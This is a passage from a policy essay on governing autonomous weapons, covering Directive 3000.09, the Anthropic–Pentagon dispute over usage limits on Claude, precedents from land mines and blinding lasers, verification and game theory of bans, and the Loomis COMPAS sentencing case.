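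Critics also disagree with the Pentagon about the purpose of the 2023 revision. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to bring more of these weapons into the arsenal. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were more favorable. They said the new flow chart and working group turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could complete, without adding major new limits on development. A clear procedure makes approval easier, but it also makes it harder for project managers to claim they didn't know a review was necessary.

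The other main weakness is that the executive branch can change the rule by itself. The deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version, and the same office grants the waivers. A successor could widen the exemptions or drop the reviews without a vote in Congress. Other governments therefore have little reason to treat the directive as a commitment.

### An update due in September 2026

That weakness became a practical concern on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it after that. It also rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on the subject.

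The memorandum doesn't specify what the new directive should contain, but it calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Its policy section doesn't mention human judgment. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon might meet that definition if operators could see what it had destroyed and correct it before the next flight, which is less than many people would expect from human control.

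EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does say that commanders remain accountable and that agencies must test their systems rigorously.

The update was due on 3 September. Tan described it as still pending in late July, and no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

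Bondar and Mande want the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. This would fix a problem, since a review of each drone could miss the program that commands all of them. Their proposed definition still wouldn't cover Lavender, or Maven as officials describe it, because it applies only to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

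The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put more of the rule into law. The defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June would write the review process and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also make that standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. A register would collect failures and near misses.

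The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only outright ban in this area would stop AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, although the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the cut went through, the office could be unable to do most of the new testing.

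On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for autonomous weapons that would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in basic form by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

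A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to it if legislation doesn't come. Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, and many of these will presumably be remotely piloted, despite the command's name. The plan doesn't alter the directive. Three senior officials can examine a few new weapons a year with some care, but if the command wants dozens, with new software every few weeks, there will be strong pressure to interpret "substantially" generously or to ask for waivers.

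### What Anthropic refused

One proposed limit on fully autonomous weapons came from Anthropic, which has supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how that relationship broke down.

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every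 contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 out of concern that adversaries might sabotage military technology. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion.

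The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The government's reasons and the two court cases

The government's public argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

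In the memo behind the designation, a Pentagon official also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The district court found no evidence that it could. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under the 2010 law was arbitrary. The day after that designation, the Pentagon official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "we are very close here". The court found this hard to reconcile with calling the company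 a hostile threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held by two votes to one that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Unless the full court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law despite losing in California.

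Neither case decided whether the military may use fully autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, though, one judge in the Washington majority said the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust Anthropic, which had given much the same reason for keeping its model out of autonomous weapons.

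### Unreliability or principle

The refusal on weapons rested mainly on the unreliability of current models, whose use would endanger soldiers and civilians. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The company objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, which better software would not address. In a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, it called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

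The division isn't exact. Anthropic said in court that giving up either limit would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei had also listed autonomous weapons in a January essay among the technologies that need "bright red lines" to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism, a danger that would grow if the weapons worked better. But the February statement contains nothing like the claim that a machine must never choose whom to kill.

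In practice, Anthropic asked for something like a moratorium and named no test that would end it. The moratorium may have had exceptions. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said that company leaders had proposed in December that officials call for permission when they needed to cross one of the lines. If he is right, Anthropic was proposing to review exceptions to its own restriction, which helps explain why the Pentagon talked about a veto. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

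The exclusion was also narrow. It did not stop Claude from helping people choose targets, and Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, when Claude was still part of Maven during the phase-out. Like the treaty proposals, the contract term did not address the quality of human approval.

### What a contract can do in place of law

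A supplier can set a limit without waiting for Congress or for consensus in Geneva, and it may know better than its customer where its model fails. It can also refuse to sell, which matters most when the customer has no good alternative. Hegseth, however, told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei reportedly told staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. An "any lawful use" term leaves the limits on use to the law and the Pentagon's own policies. Directive 3000.09 bans no autonomous weapon, so a supplier that accepts the term has no contractual ground to object if the military puts its model in an autonomous weapon that has passed review.

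Contract terms are also hard to enforce. The court called Anthropic's exclusion "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or an admission. Compliance with a treaty is also hard to verify, but a treaty at least binds governments whichever supplier they use. A company can also relax its terms when it wants the business, and voters have no say in that.

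AFPI's point about accountability is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve each operation. It is weaker against a fixed exclusion that the customer can read before signing, because the customer can go elsewhere. The district court said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Congress could fully answer the objection by writing the same exclusion into law, because elected officials would then be responsible for it.

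The June memorandum makes it harder for other suppliers to try the same thing. It orders agencies to ensure that no company has the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law permits and subject to exceptions of up to a year. It is unclear whether a written exclusion in a contract gives a company the ability to prevent use, since it would not shut off the system itself, but a judge might enforce it by ordering the use to stop.

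### What Trump and Xi said in November

Trump discussed AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" and did not limit this to weapons.

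The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. It is therefore known only from Bessent's description, and neither government has published wording that the other could cite.

Even if it were written down, "involved" would be a weak standard, because an officer who launches a Harpy is involved in the attack, and so is an analyst who rubber-stamps a name from Lavender. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague too, but the directive also requires testing and signed approval from named officials.

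## How earlier rules on land mines and blinding lasers worked

Anti-personnel mines are the nearest precedent for autonomous weapons, because no soldier chooses the person who sets one off. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW adopted Amended Protocol II, which limits how armies may use mines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel mines. Some of the largest military powers accepted only the 1996 protocol, so researchers can compare the two agreements, though the countries that chose the ban were probably those that needed mines least.

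### From limits to a ban

Amended Protocol II is meant to stop mines from killing civilians after a battle has moved on. Every anti-personnel mine must give off at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron, so that an ordinary detector can find it. Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must also destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 live after a month and ten after four months. These limits are tolerance levels in Simpson and Müller's sense, except that a treaty sets them.

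Soldiers may plant longer-lasting mines by hand if they mark, fence and watch the field, and clear it before they leave. These conditions are harder to meet, because an army retreating under fire is unlikely to stop and clear its mines, and nobody guards the fence once the army has gone.

| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Allowed if the mines are detectable and either destroy themselves or lie in a fenced, watched field | Never allowed |
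| Production and stockpiling | Allowed | Banned, except for a few mines kept for training |
| Transfer | Banned for mines that break the rules, and to anyone but a state | Banned, except for destruction or training |
| Existing stocks | No duty to destroy them | Destroy within four years |
| Mined land | Clear it, or fence and watch it, once fighting stops | Clear within ten years, with extensions |
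| Parties | More than 100, including the United States, Russia and China | 162, including none of those three |
| Oversight | Annual reports | Annual reports, and fact-finding missions if the parties vote for them |

Campaigners blamed the protocol's modest limits on the need for every state to agree. As Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a completed treaty banning mines. They negotiated the treaty outside the UN's disarmament bodies, and it came into force in March 1999.

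The protocol's definition covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches them. The ban treaty drops "primarily", so a manufacturer can't escape the ban by giving a mine a second purpose.

The treaty can allow or ban the same mine depending on how it is set off. The MON-50, for example, sprays steel fragments in one direction. According to Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, it is lawful if an operator sets it off by hand but unlawful with a tripwire or seismic sensor. A drone that can fly with or without a pilot's approval also has a choice of modes. However, a deminer can see a MON-50's tripwire, while inspecting a drone may not show which mode it was using.

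### Results since 1999

*Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine were the only treaty members still holding stocks after their deadlines, which passed in 2008 and 2010 respectively.

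Clearing land has gone more slowly. Global Rift reports that 99 countries contained mined land in 1999, compared with 57 countries and other areas by 2024, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield. Croatia became the latest in March 2026. The original target was ten years, but 26 of the 32 members with clearance deadlines in 2025 had been working on clearance for at least 20.

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The Monitor now lists 12, all outside the treaty, that make them or have not ruled out doing so. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively producing or developing them. Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which are all outside the treaty, have used mines recently. Armed groups in at least ten member countries have also used them recently, and their mines are often home-made.

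Casualties have fluctuated. The Monitor counted roughly 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013, about 9,000 in 2016 and fewer than 5,000 in 2022. The count has risen every year since, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. The 2025 total includes at least 1,955 deaths, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known.

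These totals cover unexploded shells and bombs, and mines that armed groups build themselves, as well as the weapons the treaty was written to remove from arsenals. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total, while improvised mines caused 2,077. Casualties from factory-made mines had still tripled in four years, to their highest level since 2011.

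### How much the ban changed

The land mine ban's effect is clearest on stockpiles. Armies rarely destroy working weapons without a reason, and the ban gave members a fixed deadline and required them to report their progress. But members would have destroyed some of their mines anyway. Many were decades old, and Russia destroyed millions of its own without joining the ban.

The trade in mines had also begun to shrink before the 1997 treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, although it announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024. The ban probably made the decline last by closing factories that could have resumed production when demand returned.

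Mine clearance depends mainly on money. Donors and affected countries spent $1.07 billion on mine action in 2024, and some of them would presumably have paid to clear farmland without a treaty. Deminers can cite the treaty's legal deadline when they ask for funds, but the many extensions suggest that the deadline has less influence than the budget.

Casualty counts are the weakest evidence on either side, because they mostly rise and fall with wars. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar in 2025 and 1,602 in Syria. Those two countries accounted for half the world total, and neither has joined the treaty. This could be because the ban works where governments accept it, or because peaceful countries are more likely to join. In Syria many of the victims were civilians returning home to land mined years earlier, so their injuries are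 little evidence of whether armies have recently become more or less willing to lay mines.

The claim that the ban made mines shameful even for countries that never signed is even harder to judge. Global Rift says that for years the major holdouts largely avoided using them. The United States fought few wars in those years where minefields would have helped it much, so it may have given up nothing by holding back. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a harder test, and Russia has laid mines there on a very large scale. Russia had also accepted Amended Protocol II, so the protocol's restrictions did no better than the ban at preventing this.

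The recent withdrawals are some evidence that the ban was effective. If Finland and Poland had felt free to ignore it, they would not have needed to leave before planning to make mines.

### The countries that left and the one that could not

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban treaty, the first countries to do so. All lie near Russia, and they said their security had deteriorated since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. According to figures from the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid, reported by Teknisk Ukeblad, Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that all treaty members have destroyed. Finland plans to produce a million from 2028.

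The military argument for land mines is that they let a small army slow an attack along a long border. Raymond Johansen, the head of Norwegian People's Aid, replies that mines have very limited value in modern war and that almost all their victims are civilians. Casualty figures can't settle the disagreement, because armies seldom publish their own losses and a minefield may work without injuring anyone, by making the enemy take another road.

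All five countries remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so these mines are now restricted for them rather than banned. The protocol requires their new mines to be detectable, and any laid outside fenced and monitored fields must self-destruct. If the CCW parties had dropped the protocol once the ban existed, the five would now have no treaty rules specific to these mines.

Ukraine's president also signed a decree to leave the Mine Ban Treaty on 29 June 2025. But under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal can't take effect while the country is fighting a war. The government instead informed the UN that it had suspended the treaty from 17 July. The official notice, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites only the Vienna Convention, the general law on treaties.

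Human Rights Watch (2025) describes and rejects a draft Ukrainian law's reasoning for suspending the land mine ban. When Ukraine joined the ban, it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The draft law argues that the Russian invasion was therefore a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the ban limited the country's ability to defend itself (Petrenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*).

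Human Rights Watch answers that the ban applies "under any circumstances", including wars that a member did not expect. It adds that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not cover the outbreak of hostilities between states. This seems the better reading, because Article 20 would achieve very little if a country at war could escape the ban by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

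Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members declared at their December 2025 meeting that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and that several countries, including Norway and Austria, lodged formal objections. Ukraine has not changed its position, and the Monitor's 2026 report found that Ukrainian forces had been using mines.

Article 20 prevents a country from dropping the ban during a war, when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. An autonomous weapons treaty with the same clause would probably lose some front-line members in the same way. Without the clause, they could wait until a war began and then leave. Not every country under threat leaves. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict.

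### A ban on lasers that few armies had

The CCW parties banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995 by adopting Protocol IV, a few months before they tightened the rules on mines. Several countries had been developing lasers that could burn the retina, and a Chinese company had shown a portable one at arms fairs that year. No army had used such weapons widely. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as proof that governments can prohibit a weapon before it spreads.

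Protocol IV forbids the use of laser weapons only if they are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Blinding must be one of the weapon's intended combat functions, but not necessarily the only one. The protocol also forbids transferring these weapons to anyone, but not making or storing them.

Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers is narrow. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, destroy sensors and dazzle people temporarily. Suppose a soldier aims a laser at the gunsight of an enemy tank to ruin its optics, and the magnified beam blinds the gunner. The protocol does not prohibit this, because the blindness is a side effect of a legitimate use. But armies must take feasible precautions against such injuries, including training their troops.

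Governments gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Few had bought the weapons, and armies had many other ways to disable a soldier. Generals also had reason to fear the lasers, since their own pilots and gunners would have been obvious targets. The ban's exceptions let armies keep the lasers they already relied on. About six weeks before the vote, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind permanently, which removed the most important likely objector.

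Protocol IV shows that the CCW's consensus rule can produce a ban when no major power badly wants the weapon. It is much weaker evidence that the rule can produce a ban on weapons they do want. Armies have made little use of blinding lasers since 1995, but they might not have used them much without the ban either.

Most autonomous weapons now fit this precedent poorly, because armies already use them and would find them hard to replace where the enemy jams radio links. A ban limited to autonomous drones that search for people would fit better. There is much less evidence that armies have fielded these, and a piloted drone can do the same job as long as its radio link holds. Piloted drones will become less reliable as jamming improves, so governments would find such a ban easier to accept now than in a few years.

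The phrase "specifically designed" would be a bad model for a ban on autonomous weapons because the ban would then depend on the maker's purpose. The maker of the Kargu-2, for example, denies that its drone is meant to strike autonomously. The GGE was wiser to define autonomous weapons by what they can do.

### Checking whether a weapon is autonomous

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report on themselves, and campaigners check the reports against what deminers, hospitals and journalists find. The treaty has never relied much on inspectors. The system works tolerably well because mines leave evidence. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, deminers can identify the type from what they dig up, and people usually discover a hidden minefield when somebody is hurt.

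Autonomous targeting leaves far less physical evidence than a land mine does. When a drone hits a truck, the wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or software picked the target.

Inspectors faced a similar problem when verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this case and notes that such checks rest on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent.

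An inspector could read a drone's software or test the drone on a range. Finding an autonomous mode would be enough to classify the drone as autonomous under the GGE's definition, which requires only the capability. Failing to find one would prove much less, because the owner could install it the next day. Reading the code might not help if a neural network identifies the targets, since nobody can yet determine everything a network will do by examining it. Governments also guard this software closely, partly because an enemy who studied it could learn how to fool the drone.

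A sturdier rule would require hardware that keeps the warhead unarmed until an operator sends a signal for that particular attack. Inspectors could examine a physical lock more easily than a program. But drones built to work despite jamming could no longer do so if the lock needed a signal at the last moment, and a lock that opened earlier would not stop the drone from finding a different target afterwards.

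In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would not have to publish the record, but it would send an international body a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If investigators asked about a strike, the army would hand over the record, and the investigators would check that it matched the hash.

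This method suits the Ukrainian drones whose pilots mark a target before the link fails, because the pilot's station can store the image and the time of marking even though the drone destroys itself. It cannot reveal whether the army left out an attack or faked the record from the start. Rules could deal with some omissions by presuming a breach when a strike has no record, if investigators can trace the wreckage to its owner. Even an honest record shows only that someone pressed a button. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names would still produce valid files, though the time stamps might embarrass the army by showing how short the reviews were.

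Land mines have few civilian uses, but small attack drones contain motors, cameras and processors much like those in hobby aircraft and phones. Governments could not restrict these parts without also restricting a large civilian market. They could more easily control military explosives and fuzes, or the sale of complete weapons. Such controls would do more to keep large numbers of weapons from armed groups, the main concern behind the proliferation argument, than to stop a state with its own arms industry. Manufacturers' advertising is also useful evidence of which weapons are autonomous, because companies have to describe that feature to customers in order to sell it.

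Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. Researchers could design tests for hidden modes, or recording systems that are hard to tamper with, but they can't make a government open its weapons to those tests. Many of the people who know military AI best also work for its suppliers. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, in which rival governments voluntarily exchange information about how they develop and test their systems. These exchanges may reassure a government that is nervous about its neighbour, although a government that wants to cheat can leave things out.

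### When a ban holds without verification

Verification matters more for some weapons than for others. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, have agreed to a ban that each can keep or secretly break. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
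| **A breaks the ban** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer a world in which neither has the weapon (3 each) to one in which both do (1 each). But A does better by breaking the ban whatever B does. If B keeps the ban, A gets 4 by breaking it instead of 3, and if B breaks it, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both break the ban and end up with 1 each. Promises alone do not solve this problem, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

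The result changes if having the weapon alone is worth less.

| A's position | Both keep the ban | Only A breaks it | Only B breaks it | Both break it | Does the ban hold without verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon gives a large advantage | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No |
| It mainly protects against a rival that has it | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Only with enough trust |
| It is hardly worth having | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

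In the middle row, A wants the weapon only if B has it. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B keeps the ban. Keeping the ban is worth 3*p* to A, and breaking it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A should keep the ban if *p* is at least one half. Even imperfect verification helps here, because each side only needs to be reasonably confident that the other will keep the ban.

Blinding lasers probably belong in the bottom row, which would explain why Protocol IV has survived without inspections. Mines are in the bottom row for a country with no hostile neighbours. For Finland or Poland, the relevant rival never joined the ban, so *p* is zero and mines look worth having in either of the upper rows. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, made the same point when he said, according to United24 Media, that Ukraine could not "remain constrained by agreements that our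 adversary ignores".

For a weapon in the top row, a ban works only if there is a real chance of catching cheats. Let *d* be the probability that B detects a breach in time and arms itself in response, which leaves A with 1 instead of 4. Breaking the ban is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, to A. Keeping it is worth 3, so A gains nothing by breaking it once *d* reaches one third. If being the only side with the weapon were worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be at least seven ninths, or about 78%. More decisive weapons therefore require better inspection, and inspectors currently have little ability to detect autonomy.

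If both countries own drones that a software update could make autonomous, B can answer a breach within days, so A's advantage does not last long. Fear of retaliation might therefore keep both countries from using the autonomous mode, even though nobody can verify compliance in advance. A ban on having the capability would remove the threat of retaliation along with the danger.

Fear of disgrace can also keep governments to a ban without verification. Suppose a government that breaks the ban loses 1.5 points through lost allies, lost arms sales and trouble at home. In the top row, breaking it alone is then worth 2.5, and breaking it when the rival does too is worth −0.5. Keeping the ban is better in both cases. Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty probably comply for this reason, but the original payoffs still apply to a government that doesn't mind the disgrace.

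Governments also have to guess which row they are in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how much AI weapons will matter in battle has already fuelled an arms race, because policymakers may overestimate the weapons to avoid investing too little. Two countries in the middle row could then act as if they were in the top one. Exchanging test results might correct the mistake, but a country whose weapons work well has little reason to reveal it.

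The table covers only the two governments. Armed groups don't sign treaties and are hard to threaten with retaliation in kind, so neither trust nor *d* affects them much.

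## How a Wisconsin court limited a risk score in sentencing

Conditions on a sentencing tool should be easier to enforce than conditions on a weapon, because a sentencing judge has to give reasons in open court and a higher court can review them. With a drone, an inspector may never learn whether a pilot or software picked the target. The best-known test of conditions on a sentencing tool is the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting.

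Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a computed risk assessment attached, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half.

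Loomis challenged the use of the score. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges in the state may use such scores.

### What the score means

The tool was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, developed it in 1998 to help prison and probation staff decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. According to ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some questions concern facts on file, such as earlier arrests, while others, quoted in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, ask whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

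The maker's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how the answers become a number from 1 to 10. A formula first produces a raw score. The software then ranks that score against the scores of a "norm group" of other offenders, which is divided by score into ten groups of roughly equal size. On the scale for general reoffending, raw scores in the main norm group ran from about −2.8 to 1.9, and anything above 0.6 was converted to a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

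An 8 therefore means that the defendant looks riskier than about 70% of the norm group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. The agency that buys the tool chooses the norm group, so the same answers could get a 6 when compared with prisoners and an 8 when compared with people on probation.

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He couldn't see how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret. The company told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors but withheld the details.

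COMPAS was an open-ended sentencing tool when Loomis's judge used it. A company had chosen the inputs, and the main guidance on using the result came from instructions that the state's corrections department printed in the report.

### Loomis's three complaints

Loomis argued first that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody can check a secret formula. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin judges replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the sentencing judge, so he could correct wrong answers and dispute the scores.

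That protects a defendant against clerical mistakes. Loomis could have shown that police had arrested him 10 times, not 12, but without knowing how much weight the formula gave arrests, he couldn't show that it was too much. The court also had trouble finding out how COMPAS works. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that her colleagues repeatedly asked the lawyers for both sides and got few answers. She called the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake.

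Studies of the tool's accuracy had mixed results. New York's justice department found its accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, researchers in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A second Californian study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not finished its own study.

Loomis's second complaint was that COMPAS describes groups, whereas a judge must sentence an individual. According to the corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

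The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It said that a sentence based mainly on the score might violate the defendant's rights, but that a judge who weighs the score with other evidence has more information. Judges also reason from groups without a computer, as when they assume that people with long records tend to reoffend. But a lawyer can challenge a judge's assumption once the judge states it.

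Loomis's third complaint was that COMPAS treated being male as a sign of risk. The state said that COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women, which the practitioners' guide describes as the default. The court held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not claimed a violation of his constitutional right to equal protection, so the court didn't rule on that.

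However, when each gender is ranked separately, a judge who assumes a high score means the same risk for everyone could overestimate the risk from women, a problem the court did not discuss. Women reoffend less than men on average, so a woman who ranks high among women may be less likely to reoffend than a man who ranks equally high among men. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that in Florida, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

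### What judges may do with the score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted the use of COMPAS without banning it.

| Decision | May the judge use the score? |
|---|---|
| Sending a low-risk offender to an alternative instead of prison | Yes, as one factor |
| Whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community | Yes, but it may not settle the question |
| Conditions of probation or supervision, and responses to violations | Yes, as one factor |
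| Whether to imprison the offender | No |
| How severe the sentence should be | No |

The judge must also explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. The court barred judges from using the score to decide how severe a sentence should be, because COMPAS estimates only the risk of reoffending and the offender's need for treatment, while a sentence is also meant to punish and deter.

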